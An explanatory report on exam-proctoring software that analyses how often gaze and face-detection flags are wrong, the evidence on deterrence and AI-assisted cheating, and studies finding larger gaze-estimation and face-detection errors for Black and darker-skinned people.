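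Human review, which vendors emphasize, could remove some false flags. Proctortrack's *Zero Humans, Total Security* adds that flagging lets institutions review only exceptional cases. This makes sense as a way to save time. In the 5% example, an instructor would watch 64 recordings instead of 1,000, and the share of cheats among those 64 would be eight times the share in the whole class. The 49 honest students would lose nothing if the reviewer cleared them all.

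Duolingo's experiment with fake alerts suggests that some false flags would survive review. Under the better guidelines, Duolingo's proctors rejected 71% of false copying alerts and 13% of true ones. If reviewers rejected gaze flags at the same rates, they would uphold about 14 of the 49 false flags and 13 of the 15 true ones. By this rough calculation, review could double the share of flags that are correct, but about half of the people still flagged would be honest, so a flag would remain far short of proof.

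### Deterrence and exam scores

Proctoring can be useful even if it catches almost nobody, as long as students believe it might catch them. Most of the Twente students thought Proctorio would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compared the software to a placebo. They also noted that some crude methods, such as sitting next to a friend and working together, would be so easy to detect that none of the cheating students in their study tried them. Deterrence matters to honest students too. Coghlan and colleagues argue that students who know others are cheating have to choose between their own interests and their integrity.

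The best evidence for deterrence comes from exam scores, which tend to be lower when someone is watching. Topaz and Bahl describe a study by Dendir and Maxwell (2020), who compared 648 students in two online courses before and after webcam proctoring was introduced. Average scores under proctoring were 18.6 percentage points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. Bergmans and colleagues describe a study by Alessio and colleagues (2017), who found that unproctored students in a medical terminology course scored 14% higher than proctored ones and spent twice as long on the test.

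A larger body of research suggests a smaller gap. Steger and colleagues (2020) combined 49 studies of ability tests, with more than 100,000 participants, and found that unproctored scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher than proctored ones. The gap was concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to find online, as we would expect if looking up answers caused much of it.

Stress could explain part of the difference. Hylton and colleagues (2016) found a difference of only 3% and attributed it to the anxiety of being watched. People who finish a proctored test may also differ from those who withdraw. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues (2014) with 295 participants, 30% withdrew from the proctored test and 19% from the unproctored one.

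Some researchers doubt that cheating in unproctored exams was ever a large problem. Chan and Ahn (2023) studied about 2,000 students at an American university and found a correlation of 0.59 between their unproctored and proctored scores. Students who did well in one setting tended to do well in the other, which the researchers took as a sign that cheating was either rare or ineffective. Newton (2023) objected that unproctored scores in the same data were 0.4 standard deviations higher overall and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions, and a correlation can stay fairly high even when most scores rise.

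That study predates public access to modern AI assistants. In the 2026 Brown University economics class, the 59 students who finished the course averaged 95.7 on the take-home midterm and 48.8 on the supervised final. Topaz and Bahl found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two exams, while their models of the innocent explanations predicted about 0.4 to 0.7. Midterm answers written by AI would explain this, but so would a final that tested largely different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that it is impossible to tell from the scores which students cheated, if any did.

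These comparisons support supervising exams but offer little support for gaze flags. Dendir and Maxwell's students took their proctored exams under Respondus Monitor, whose published list of flags does not include gaze direction. Proctorio quotes a lecturer who says the difference between online and face-to-face scores disappeared once the online exams were proctored. The lecturer attributes the change in students' behaviour to blocking new windows and tabs and to students knowing that someone might review their activity. A university could keep both the blocking and the possibility of review without flagging anyone for looking away.

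### Cheating without looking away

Gaze flags work best against students whose help is off the screen, such as notes on the wall or a phone beside the laptop. An AI assistant on the exam computer can display its answer next to the question, so the student's eyes don't have to leave the screen. A lockdown browser is meant to prevent this, but several of the Twente cheats used other programs despite similar restrictions, and neither Proctorio nor most of the reviewers noticed. AI also means a student can cheat with less looking, because an assistant can return a complete answer that takes one glance to read, while a student with a textbook may have to search several pages.

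Smart glasses further weaken the link between looking away and cheating, because a student can use them to cheat while appearing on webcam to read the exam. They look much like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, small speakers and, in some models, a display in the lens. The camera can capture a question, and an AI model can return the answer as speech or as text on the display. A display off to one side would draw the eyes slightly away from the exam, but webcam methods with errors of several degrees could easily miss this movement.

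Honest students continue to look away to think even as cheats change their methods. If the software in the earlier example flagged only 10% of the cheats instead of half, it would raise three true flags and the same 49 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop from 24% to 6%.

Some researchers look for signs of AI use in computer activity instead of gaze. In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) examined the exam logs of 52 first-year students in Türkiye for events such as copying text, right-clicking and leaving the exam window. Akçapınar labelled 23 of them high-risk, although a proctor was in the room during the exam. These labels reflect suspicious events rather than confirmed cheating, and an honest student can also click on another window.

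## Is gaze estimation less accurate for some racial groups?

Limited direct evidence suggests that gaze estimation makes larger errors for Black people than for white people, at least in research models. Most of it comes from an April 2026 study by Akgül and colleagues, the first extensive evaluation of fairness in gaze estimation from ordinary images. They did not test any proctoring products.

### Five models and two datasets

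The researchers trained five published models (CrossGaze, L2CS-Net, PureGaze, GazeTR and MCGaze) on Gaze360, a set of images taken indoors and outdoors. They compared the models' average angular error (the angle between the true and predicted gaze) across groups, both on Gaze360 and on GazeCapture, the phone and tablet dataset. None of the models had trained on GazeCapture, so those results measure accuracy on unfamiliar cameras and settings.

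Neither dataset records race, so the researchers added labels using FairFace, a program that guesses race and gender from a face, and a human annotator corrected its obvious mistakes. The labels were Caucasian, Asian, Afro-American and "Unsure", and the researchers left people labeled "Unsure" out of the analysis. This method is crude. The labels reflect how someone looked to a program and an annotator, which may differ from how that person identifies, and there is no label for Latino or Middle Eastern people. The labels also don't measure skin tone, so people with very different complexions can be in the same group.

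Images labelled Caucasian make up 60% of Gaze360 and 75% of GazeCapture. Images labelled Afro-American make up only about 7% of each.

| Model and test dataset | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CrossGaze, Gaze360 | 9.8° | 10.2° | 10.7° |
| L2CS-Net, Gaze360 | 10.4° | 11.0° | 11.8° |
| PureGaze, Gaze360 | 10.7° | 11.1° | 12.3° |
| GazeTR, Gaze360 | 10.2° | 11.4° | 11.7° |
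| MCGaze, Gaze360 | 10.3° | 11.3° | 11.7° |
| CrossGaze, GazeCapture | 16.8° | 17.6° | 21.2° |
| L2CS-Net, GazeCapture | 18.1° | 17.5° | 19.7° |
| PureGaze, GazeCapture | 16.4° | 16.4° | 18.6° |
| GazeTR, GazeCapture | 19.5° | 16.6° | 20.0° |
| MCGaze, GazeCapture | 40.8° | 41.8° | 37.7° |

On Gaze360, every model was most accurate for the group labelled Caucasian and least accurate for the group labelled Afro-American. The difference in error between those two groups was 0.8 to 1.5 degrees, or 9% to 15% of the Caucasian group's error.

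On GazeCapture, the errors were much larger for all three groups. Four of the five models were again less accurate for the Afro-American group than for the Caucasian group, by 0.4 degrees (GazeTR) to 4.4 degrees (CrossGaze). MCGaze was more accurate for the Afro-American group, but its average error was about 40 degrees. A laptop screen extends only about 16 degrees either side of centre, so MCGaze was useless on these images for every group, and the differences between its errors for each group mean little.

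The results for the Asian group are less consistent. All five models were less accurate for the Asian group than for the Caucasian group on Gaze360, but L2CS-Net and GazeTR were more accurate for the Asian group on GazeCapture, GazeTR by 3 degrees. Differences between men and women were mostly small, and below 0.7 degrees on both datasets if MCGaze is excluded.

### Beyond the averages

Because flags depend on a threshold, the share of large errors matters more than the average. Two of the fairness measures that Akgül and colleagues used help here. Let $E_s(\tau)$ be the share of group $s$'s frames with an error of at most $\tau$ degrees. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between two groups' shares at any $\tau$, and the Wasserstein distance adds up the differences over every $\tau$:

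$$KS = \max_\tau \left|E_s(\tau) - E_{s'}(\tau)\right| \qquad W = \int \left|E_s(\tau) - E_{s'}(\tau)\right| d\tau$$

For CrossGaze on GazeCapture, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the error distributions of the Caucasian and Afro-American groups was 0.17. This means that the share of frames with an error above any given threshold differed between the groups by at most 17 percentage points. On Gaze360, this maximum difference ranged from 6 points for CrossGaze to 12 for MCGaze and PureGaze.

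Comparing the Wasserstein distance with the difference between the two groups' average errors shows whether the choice of threshold could reverse the disadvantage. The two are equal only if one group has at least as many errors as the other above every threshold. For CrossGaze on GazeCapture, both are 4.37 degrees. They also match for L2CS-Net and PureGaze, so with these three models no threshold would favour the Afro-American group. For GazeTR, however, the Wasserstein distance is 2.58 degrees although the averages differ by only 0.44, so which group had more errors above the threshold would depend on where a company set it.

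### How many people are behind the figures

Akgül and colleagues also found statistically significant differences in every comparison between the Caucasian and Afro-American groups. Their tests overstate the certainty because they treat each frame as independent evidence. Consecutive frames usually show the same face in the same light, so a thousand frames of one person provide little more evidence about a racial group than a few do.

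The paper that introduced *Gaze360* describes 238 participants. If each contributed the same number of images, only about 16 would be in the Afro-American group, and fewer still in the part of the dataset used for testing. Two or three people with reflective glasses could noticeably change that group's average. GazeCapture is better in this respect, since 7% of its 1,474 recording sessions is roughly 100. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) repeated each training run five times, according to *Gaze Estimation Diversity*, the page where they share the trained models. Repetition makes it less likely that the gaps are accidents of training, but it doesn't increase the number of people in the datasets.

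The gaze directions treated as correct can also contain errors. *DHECA-SuperGaze* (2025) reports incorrect annotations in Gaze360 and supplies corrections. GazeCapture has no three-dimensional gaze directions, so Akgül and colleagues had to convert its labels. Such errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common or larger in one group, which is possible if the groups were recorded in different places.

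### What the gap could do at a threshold

A few degrees of extra error can have a large effect on the number of false flags. Suppose honest students look at the centre of the screen and the software marks a frame as "away" whenever its error exceeds 25 degrees. Suppose also that the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, centred on zero and equally spread in a bell curve. The total error then follows what statisticians call a Rayleigh distribution. If $m$ is a group's average error and $t$ is the threshold, the share of frames that the software wrongly marks is

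$$P(\text{error} > t) = \exp\left(-\frac{\pi t^2}{4m^2}\right)$$

With CrossGaze's averages, this gives:

| Test dataset | Average error, Caucasian | Average error, Afro-American | Frames wrongly marked, Caucasian | Frames wrongly marked, Afro-American |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GazeCapture | 16.8° | 21.2° | 18% | 33% |
| Gaze360 | 9.8° | 10.7° | 0.6% | 1.4% |

On Gaze360, the average error is only 9% larger for the Afro-American group, but the share of wrongly marked frames is more than twice as large. This is because the 25-degree threshold is far above both groups' averages, and a slightly wider spread of errors raises the frequency of rare, very large errors proportionally the most. A more lenient threshold would therefore reduce false flags for everyone but increase the ratio between the groups' false-flag rates.

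These percentages are illustrative rather than measured. The Rayleigh assumption fits one published result well. For CrossGaze on GazeCapture, it implies a maximum difference of 17 percentage points between the groups, which matches the measured maximum. But that maximum occurs at about 21 degrees, and the assumption may not fit as well for the rare errors that determine the Gaze360 row.

The figures are also per frame, so a duration rule could change them. If errors were independent between frames, the earlier rule of 15 "away" frames in a row at five frames per second would produce a false flag in fewer than one 90-minute exam in 500, even at a 33% error rate, and the racial gap would practically disappear. If instead each student's error stayed the same throughout the exam, the rule would have no effect, and the software would flag 33% of honest students in one group and 18% in the other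 from start to finish.

Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes, and Akgül and colleagues' published averages do not show where. A test of a commercial webcam tracker suggests that much of the error is steady, meaning that the tracker tends to be wrong in the same direction while someone looks at one spot. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) asked 505 people to look at dots on their own screens. The tracker's estimates were typically 2.4 cm from the dot but scattered by only 1.05 cm around their own centre.

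If errors were completely steady, a flag would also be weaker evidence of cheating for students in the group with more errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 3% of each group cheats and the software flags half of those who do. If the false positive rate were 18% for the Caucasian group and 33% for the Afro-American group, about 8% of flagged students in the Caucasian group would have cheated, compared with about 4% in the Afro-American group.

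### Why the errors might differ

Akgül and colleagues did not test what caused the gaps but suggest several explanations. One is that low contrast or poor lighting makes the eyes harder to make out in some images. Webcams adjust their exposure automatically, and a camera that darkens the picture to compensate for a bright window can leave little detail around the eyes of a person with dark skin. This would remain a problem even if the training data represented every group equally.

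The network may also fail to separate gaze from the rest of a person's appearance. It could learn a typical correction for faces of a certain kind instead of learning how eyes move, and apply it badly to faces that were rare in training. Or an apparent racial difference may come from the recording conditions. If most of the Black participants in a dataset sat in one dim room, errors caused by the lighting would look like errors related to race.

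Eye shape is another possible cause. A narrower eye opening hides more of the iris, which gives the software less visual information. Belopolsky and Perdreau found that error grew as the height of the eye opening decreased relative to its width, with a difference of about 1.6 cm on the screen between the most open and the narrowest eyes in their sample. According to *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience*, narrow eyes reduce the accuracy and precision of eye tracking in general. Eye shape varies within every racial group, but a difference in the averages could still produce a racial gap in accuracy.

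Most of the evidence on eye colour comes from technologies other than webcam gaze estimation. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* reports that infrared trackers produce less precise data for people with blue eyes than for people with brown eyes. That result may not apply to webcams, which use visible light, in which a dark iris looks different. *Impact of Iris Pigmentation on Performance Bias in Visible Iris Verification Systems* (2024) used visible light and found differences in performance between blue and dark irises that depended on which phones took the pictures. But iris verification checks who a person is, so this shows only that iris colour can affect software that analyses images of the eye.

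Equipment could also matter. Belopolsky and Perdreau's tracker had a larger error on desktop computers (2.9 cm) than on laptops (2.3 cm). In *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?*, Lau and Kasneci (2026) analysed webcam recordings of 205 people and found that operating system and session length helped predict the quality of the gaze data. If students in one racial group more often have older computers or badly lit rooms, they could get more false flags even from software that is equally accurate for every face under the same conditions.

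### Other tests of webcam gaze

Few researchers have checked for racial differences in the accuracy of gaze estimation. *Validated assessment tools for screen media use*, a systematic review of ways to measure screen use, notes that few of the studies it covers reported race. It also warns that skin colour and lighting can affect software that detects when someone is looking at a screen. The three most relevant recent studies have mixed results.

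Belopolsky and Perdreau's result is the most reassuring. The tracker's error did not differ reliably between regions, and their participants included 199 people living in Europe, 107 in western, central and southern Asia and 67 in Africa. The error also did not depend on the brightness of the face or the contrast of the image. It was larger for people who wore glasses (2.9 cm) than for people who did not (2.4 cm).

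This is still weak evidence that the tracker works equally well for every race. Where people live doesn't reliably indicate their race, and the brightness of a face in a picture depends on lighting as well as skin. Only 22 participants lived in eastern or south-eastern Asia, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference for them. If the tracker failed to start, the session ended, so the results exclude anyone for whom that happened. The two researchers founded the company that sells the tracker and own shares in it.

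Software that tracks infants' gaze performs a task closer to proctoring. Erel, Shannon and colleagues (2023), in *iCatcher+*, used human annotations to train a model to label each video frame as showing a child looking left, right or away. They balanced the training and test videos by age, gender and race or ethnicity. The model's average agreement with human annotators stayed above 80% across race, skin tone and eye colour.

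Accuracy can still differ considerably between groups above that floor. The model agreed with a human on 95% of frames in videos from California and 91% in videos from Senegal, while two humans agreed 98% of the time on both sets. The gap may not be due to race, since the Senegalese videos varied more in setting and lighting and there were fewer of them to train on. The comparisons also exclude frames in which the software found no usable face, about a fifth of the frames in the videos that families recorded at home. In the remaining home-video frames, when a human saw the child looking at the screen, the model chose "away" 5.5% of the time. Adults taking an exam move much less than babies, so a proctoring program might make fewer such mistakes.

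*Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) offers an indirect sign that webcams may record some groups less well. In the study, 2,993 US adults looked at news images at home. Black participants appeared to spend 12% longer than white participants on each fixation, a pause in which the eyes rest on one place. The gap fell to between 7% and 8% when the analysis held recording quality constant, which suggests that quality differed between the two groups. The remaining difference may be real, because a laboratory tracker also recorded longer fixations for Black students than for white ones, though that sample included only 29 Black students. Neither percentage measures how often the software was wrong about where someone was looking.

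### Attempts to even out the errors

The obvious technical remedy is to give under-represented groups more influence during training. Akgül and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. Oversampling duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Resampling keeps the original images but makes the training program pick those from small groups more often. Loss reweighting makes an error on a small group count for more when the network adjusts itself. The weight for group $s$ in the last two methods is

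$$w_s = \frac{N}{N_s}$$

where $N$ is the total number of images and $N_s$ is the number in the group. On the counts for the whole of Gaze360, an image labelled Afro-American gets about nine times the weight of one labelled Caucasian.

The next table shows how many degrees larger the average error on Gaze360 was for the Afro-American group than for the Caucasian group.

| Model | No correction | Oversampling | Resampling | Loss reweighting |
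|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CrossGaze | 0.8° | 1.5° | 1.2° | 0.7° |
| L2CS-Net | 1.4° | 1.2° | 1.1° | 0.9° |
| PureGaze | 1.5° | 1.1° | 0.7° | 1.2° |
| GazeTR | 1.5° | 1.4° | 1.4° | 1.7° |
| MCGaze | 1.5° | 2.1° | 1.3° | −1.6° |

No method helped every model. Oversampling almost doubled CrossGaze's gap. Loss reweighting reversed MCGaze's gap but raised its average error for all three groups, from 10–12 degrees to 17–18. Across all the fairness measures, comparisons and datasets, resampling and loss reweighting each improved results in 77 of 160 cases, and oversampling did so in 68. These counts slightly understate how much the methods helped, because one of the measures was a significance level that was often already at its limit.

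Resampling looks like the best of the three for this gap. It narrowed the difference for four of the five models on Gaze360 and for all four usable models on GazeCapture. With GazeTR on GazeCapture, however, it made the two groups' errors practically equal, at 20.6 degrees, by increasing both.

Akgül and colleagues think these methods disappoint because they change how much each image counts without changing what is in it. If the eyes are hard to see in a dark photograph, using it nine times only makes the network more likely to memorise its noise. Reweighting by race also doesn't remove a link between race and lighting in the dataset. They recommend collecting more balanced data but warn that equal numbers may not be enough. They also rule out simply correcting the model's predictions by race afterwards, because the right correction depends on the image.

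Calibrating the software to each student corrects that student's own consistent error, whether it comes from skin tone, eye shape or a poor webcam, so it needs no racial labels. Belopolsky and Perdreau calibrated their tracker for every participant, which may be one reason they found an average error of 2.3 degrees, about half the size of CrossGaze's racial gap on GazeCapture.

Calibration also has limits. The tracker's average error rose from 3.2 to 3.8 cm between two rounds of dots separated by a three-minute game in which participants moved their heads, and an exam lasts much longer. About 9% of participants did not get the error below 3 cm in up to three calibration attempts. A proctoring company that relied on calibration would have to either stop such students from starting the exam or let them take it with gaze estimates it knew were poor.

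## What have tests of proctoring products found about race?

Researchers testing proctoring products for racial bias have mostly measured whether the software finds a face, and in one case whether it matches the face to the right person. They have not measured whether it estimates gaze less accurately for some groups. In the most detailed test, which used real exams from autumn 2020, Respondus Monitor flagged students with darker skin about five times as often as students with lighter skin.

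### Flags at the University of Louisville

For *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) collected the reports that Respondus Monitor gives instructors. The reports covered 357 students in four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, with one exam per course.

A researcher classified each student's skin tone by comparing the photograph from the start of the exam with an expanded Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin-colour categories with several shades in each. A second researcher also classified 40 of the photographs. The two chose the same category for only 47% of these, but were within one category of each other for 97.5%. The team therefore merged the six categories into three groups: 41 students with darker skin, 187 with medium skin and 129 with lighter skin.

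| Average per student | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four fifths of the difference between the darker and lighter groups. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely than the others to get a medium or high priority score. The software rated 82% of all students low, 5% medium and 13% high.

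The software found no face for 22% of exam time in the darker group and 8% in the lighter group, a ratio of just under three to one. The ratio for flagged time was larger, at almost five to one. A rule that ignores short lapses in face detection and flags long ones could cause the larger ratio, just as a lenient gaze threshold can increase the ratio between two groups' false flags.

The researchers also compared students by self-reported race. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and white students for 0.85 minutes. Black students also had more flags and higher priority scores than white students. No other pair of racial groups differed significantly on these measures.

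Women with darker skin fared worst, and were 4.4 times as likely to be flagged as women with medium skin and 5.6 times as likely as women with lighter skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that these women face much more bias than men with darker skin, but the evidence for this is weaker. The study included only 24 women and 17 men with darker skin, and the software detected their faces for a similar share of the exam (78% for women and 81% for men). With so few men, a real disadvantage could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Women with darker skin also had more flags for internet interruptions than any other group, which may explain part of the difference.

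### Could behaviour or lighting explain the gap?

If students with darker skin had cheated more, the extra flags might have been correct. To check, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. Twelve showed possible cheating, such as a second screen, a conversation about the exam or repeated looks away from the camera. Of these 12 students, nine were white and none was Black; ten had medium skin tones. Some may have been honest, since people also look away to think, and the researchers could have missed cheating off camera.

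The software had rated eight of the 12 students who showed possible cheating as low priority, and the other four as medium or high. Twelve students picked at random would include at least four with a medium or high rating about 15% of the time, so the four higher ratings are only weak evidence that the score identifies cheats at all. If the missing recordings were typical, about 54 of the 298 had a medium or high rating, and four of those, or about 7%, showed possible cheating.

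The researchers found no significant racial difference in how many students covered part of their face or left the frame. But they recorded only whether a student did so during the exam, not how often, so differences in movement could still explain some of the flags.

Lighting probably contributed to the gap. Students with darker or medium skin were more likely than students with lighter skin to have the light behind them or to one side instead of in front. Yoder-Himes and colleagues thought this difference was too small to explain the gap, and the position of the light did not predict flags across all students. But light from behind could matter more for students with dark skin, because their faces may lose most of their detail in the picture.

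Lighting could also have distorted the skin-tone groups, because the researchers judged skin colour from the exam photographs. A dim room makes a student's skin look darker and their face harder to detect. That would link apparent skin colour to detection problems even if the software worked equally well for every skin colour. The comparison by self-reported race avoids this problem and still shows a gap between Black and white students, whose lighting did not differ significantly.

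The size of the gap is uncertain. One of the 12 possible cheats had 57 flags, and one such student would raise the average of a group of 41 by 1.4. The significance tests are less sensitive to such extremes because they rank students instead of averaging their flags. But they do not adjust for the course a student was taking, so differences between the four exams could have affected the comparison.

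Yoder-Himes and colleagues had no data on whether instructors accused anyone because of a flag. In Louisville's records of formal cheating reports, the software was never the main evidence and was supporting evidence in three cases. Instructors' informal accounts suggested that they often relied on the software but rarely reported cases to the college, so the formal records may miss most of the consequences.

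These results come from the version of Respondus Monitor in use in autumn 2020. The company may have improved its face detection since then, but no one appears to have published a replication on a newer version.

### The face detector in Proctorio

Respondus does not publish its detection method, so the Louisville results don't show why the software lost some faces. In 2021, Lucy Satheesan, a software researcher and a student at a school that used Proctorio, examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension. According to Vice's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* (2021), the face detection files had the same names as files from OpenCV, a free library of image-analysis software, and produced identical results on the same faces. A security researcher whom Vice consulted recreated the analysis.

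Satheesan ran the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by race. The models failed to find a face in 57% of the images labelled Black, the highest rate of any group. The rate was 41% for Middle Eastern faces, 40% for white faces, 37% for East Asian faces, 35% for Southeast Asian or Indian faces and 33%, the lowest, for Latino faces.

These percentages can't be the failure rates in real exams, because a product that missed 40% of white students would be unusable. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a blog post updated in 2023, Proctorio objects that FairFace contains children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces, and that none of the pictures came from a webcam. This could explain why the models did badly on every group, but not why they did worst on Black faces, unless the pictures of Black people were harder in some other way.

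In another post with the same title, Proctorio concedes that OpenCV's default models "might have bias in them" but says that it trains its own models on webcam images balanced by perceived gender, skin tone and age. It says that it included the default models in the product to compare them with its own, and that the files outsiders tested were either outdated or decoys. If this is correct, it matters more than Proctorio's first objection, because Satheesan would have measured a detector that did not decide whether a student's face was visible. When Vice asked in 2021 whether the product used OpenCV's models, however, the company's spokesperson did not answer directly.

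The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran its own test of Proctorio's software in 2023 after the company refused to show it an audit. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that the software missed Black faces most often, and that three academics who saw the results agreed they showed discrimination. Proctorio again replied that the images were unrealistic and had not come from webcams.

### The same type of detector on real people

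A more recent experiment avoids the problem of unsuitable photographs. For *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) asked 624 volunteers to stand in front of two kiosks designed to photograph travellers. One kiosk used OpenCV's Haar cascade, an older detector that searches for patterns of light and dark, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them. Proctorio says it originally chose OpenCV for this type of feature.

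The kiosk with the Haar cascade failed to get a usable picture of 44 people, and the other kiosk, whose maker does not disclose its detector, failed for two. To test whether the detector was responsible, Cook and colleagues ran three free detectors on the second kiosk's pictures. The Haar cascade missed 8.4% of the faces, a detector from the Dlib library missed 4.0%, and a neural network missed none. On posed photographs against a grey background, all three missed almost no faces.

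The researchers measured the lightness of each volunteer's skin with an instrument held against the temples. They then fitted a statistical model to the Haar cascade's failures on the kiosk pictures:

$$P(\text{face missed}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(4.00 + z - 1.46h - 2.00g)}$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations lighter than average a person's skin is, so it is negative for skin darker than average. The variable $h$ is 1 for someone with a head covering and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is defined the same way for glasses. For people with neither, the predicted failure rate ranges from 0.3% for the lightest skin in the sample to 24% for the darkest.

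For less extreme skin tones, the model predicts a failure rate of 4.7% for someone whose skin is one standard deviation darker than average and 0.7% for someone one standard deviation lighter. If both wear glasses, the rates rise to 27% and 4.7%. Once the model included skin lightness, self-reported race did not improve it enough to be worth keeping.

In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio argues that face detection depends on lighting for users of every skin colour. This is true, but the detector Cook and colleagues tested missed people with darker skin more often even though all the volunteers stood at the same marked spot in front of the same kiosk. Conditions vary more for students at home, who choose their own rooms and lamps.

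Cook and colleagues tested OpenCV's default model on one picture per person, while a proctoring product has its own settings and can check a student's face thousands of times, so the experiment does not measure what happens in Proctorio. But the result suggests the problem is avoidable. The neural network that found every face has files dating from 2018 or earlier, so a free and much better detector existed before universities adopted proctoring software during the pandemic.

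### Audits by the vendors

Proctorio says it has tested its own models on its own webcam images. The issue reached Congress in 2020 after reports that exam software had failed to identify students of colour. The EDU Ledger's *Online proctoring companies respond to senators' equity concerns* describes how ExamSoft, ProctorU and Proctorio replied to senators' questions.

In its reply, Proctorio (2021) wrote that it had "not verified a single instance" of less accurate monitoring because of skin tone, religious dress or other physical characteristics. It added that it could not have succeeded in countries such as India, Nigeria and Kenya if its product had "race-based" defects. Neither argument can replace a test. Universities buy the software, and they could renew a contract even if some students had to try several times before the software detected their faces.

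The letter also announced that Proctorio had hired BABL AI, a consultancy, to advise on a new version of its algorithms and then audit that version. The algorithms determine whether a face is present and which direction it is looking, so the audit could have covered flags for looking away as well as for missing faces. Proctorio has since maintained that its auditors "found no measurable bias", but it offers the reports only to current and prospective clients. Without the number of people tested, the lighting or the error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors could have detected a gap like Louisville's.

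In the Netherlands, a Black student complained that Proctorio had trouble detecting her face. The education minister told parliament that her university, relying on a confidential study by the software's maker, had been unable to establish discrimination (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

New York City requires annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, along with a public summary of the results. *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (Brown, 2024) reports BABL AI's audit of software from HackerRank, which sells hiring tests. The software checks webcam images for a missing face, several faces or a change of face. HackerRank tested the software itself, and BABL AI examined its methods and documents. To three decimal places, the share of images the software did not flag was 1.000 for every racial group and for both men and women.

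The test images came from FairFace, the dataset that Proctorio considers unsuitable. HackerRank's detector evidently performed far better on them than the OpenCV models that Satheesan tested, although the two tests used different samples. This suggests that Satheesan's high failure rates were due to the OpenCV models as well as the photographs.

HackerRank's result has limits too. Brown warns that the amount and quality of the data were limited, and FairFace does not reproduce the conditions of a candidate sitting in a dim room. It is also unclear how many images HackerRank used, because it reports 100 per category but its results list 2,000 or more for each combination of race and gender. In practice, the flagging rule protects candidates from many detection errors. The system raises its "no face" flag only if it finds no face in 90% of a candidate's pictures, so a detector could miss the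 face in half of them without triggering the flag.

### Face recognition in bar exams

Some proctoring software also checks a student's identity after it finds a face. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, studied Examplify, ExamSoft's program for law exams, which 99 of the top 180 US law schools used. Examplify compared a student's face with a stored photograph before the exam, and the school or bar association could set it to repeat the check during the exam. The researchers found that it used face-api.js, a free face recognition program, with its publicly available models.

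They tested face-api.js and four other recognition programs on photographs of people whose race other researchers had labelled. The photographs came from the datasets MORPH-II (government photographs), LFWA+ (pictures from everyday settings) and VGGFace2 (pictures from internet searches). The table gives the false non-match rate, the share of same-person comparisons in which a program failed to match the two pictures.

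| Program | MORPH-II, Black | MORPH-II, white | LFWA+, Black | LFWA+, white | VGGFace2, Black | VGGFace2, white |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| face-api.js | 0.57% | 1.1% | 23% | 22% | 20% | 13% |
| FaceNet | 6.8% | 9.7% | 15% | 15% | 26% | 17% |
| VGG-Face | 3.6% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| OpenFace | 6.0% | 4.6% | 13% | 12% | 18% | 10% |
| ArcFace | 11% | 13% | 30% | 24% | 34% | 21% |

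The racial gap depended heavily on the set of photographs. On VGGFace2, face-api.js failed to recognise Black people about one and a half times as often as white people. On LFWA+ the rates were almost equal, and on MORPH-II it failed less often for Black people than for white people. Its failure rate for Asian people also varied, from 0% on MORPH-II to 14% on VGGFace2 and 18% on LFWA+. A bar association therefore could not use one average or one set of images to predict which candidates would have trouble.

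VGG-Face matched strangers to each other in 42% to 83% of comparisons across the three image sets, so it would have let many impostors take the exam. Accepting so many people kept its rejection rates low, which makes it appear to be the fairest choice on two of the sets.

Burgess and colleagues tested face-api.js on sets of images, not on real bar candidates. Across four sets, including one without a racial breakdown, its average false non-match rate was 11.5%. The rate in exams could be very different, because candidates can adjust the camera and try again. Face-api.js still recognised most people who had turned their heads by 60 degrees, so an ordinary glance to the side would rarely make it report a different person. Large changes in lighting caused many more failures, which could affect anyone whose exam began in daylight and ended after dark. Burgess and colleagues recommend that humans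 check identity rather than software.

### What is known about gaze flags

No proctoring company or university appears to have published its gaze flags broken down by race. BABL AI's audit of HackerRank did not cover eye movement, which HackerRank says its Proctor Mode now analyses. Duolingo's fairness research covers nationality rather than race. The most direct evidence of a racial gap in products that estimate gaze still comes from research models, which made larger errors for Black people.

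The face detection results are more relevant to products that treat a missing face as a sign that the student looked away, as Proctorio appears to do. If its detector missed dark-skinned faces more often, students with dark skin would get more flags for looking away, even while they were reading the questions. In Respondus Monitor, the same failure produces a "missing from frame" flag instead.

A university could check gaze flags for racial differences using much the same method as Yoder-Himes and colleagues. It already has the flags in its instructors' reports, and its records often include students' self-reported race. Because a difference in flags could reflect a difference in behaviour, it would also need reviewers to watch a sample of recordings from each group and count how often and for how long each student actually looked away. Reviewers who did not know which moments the software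 had flagged would be less likely to repeat its mistakes.

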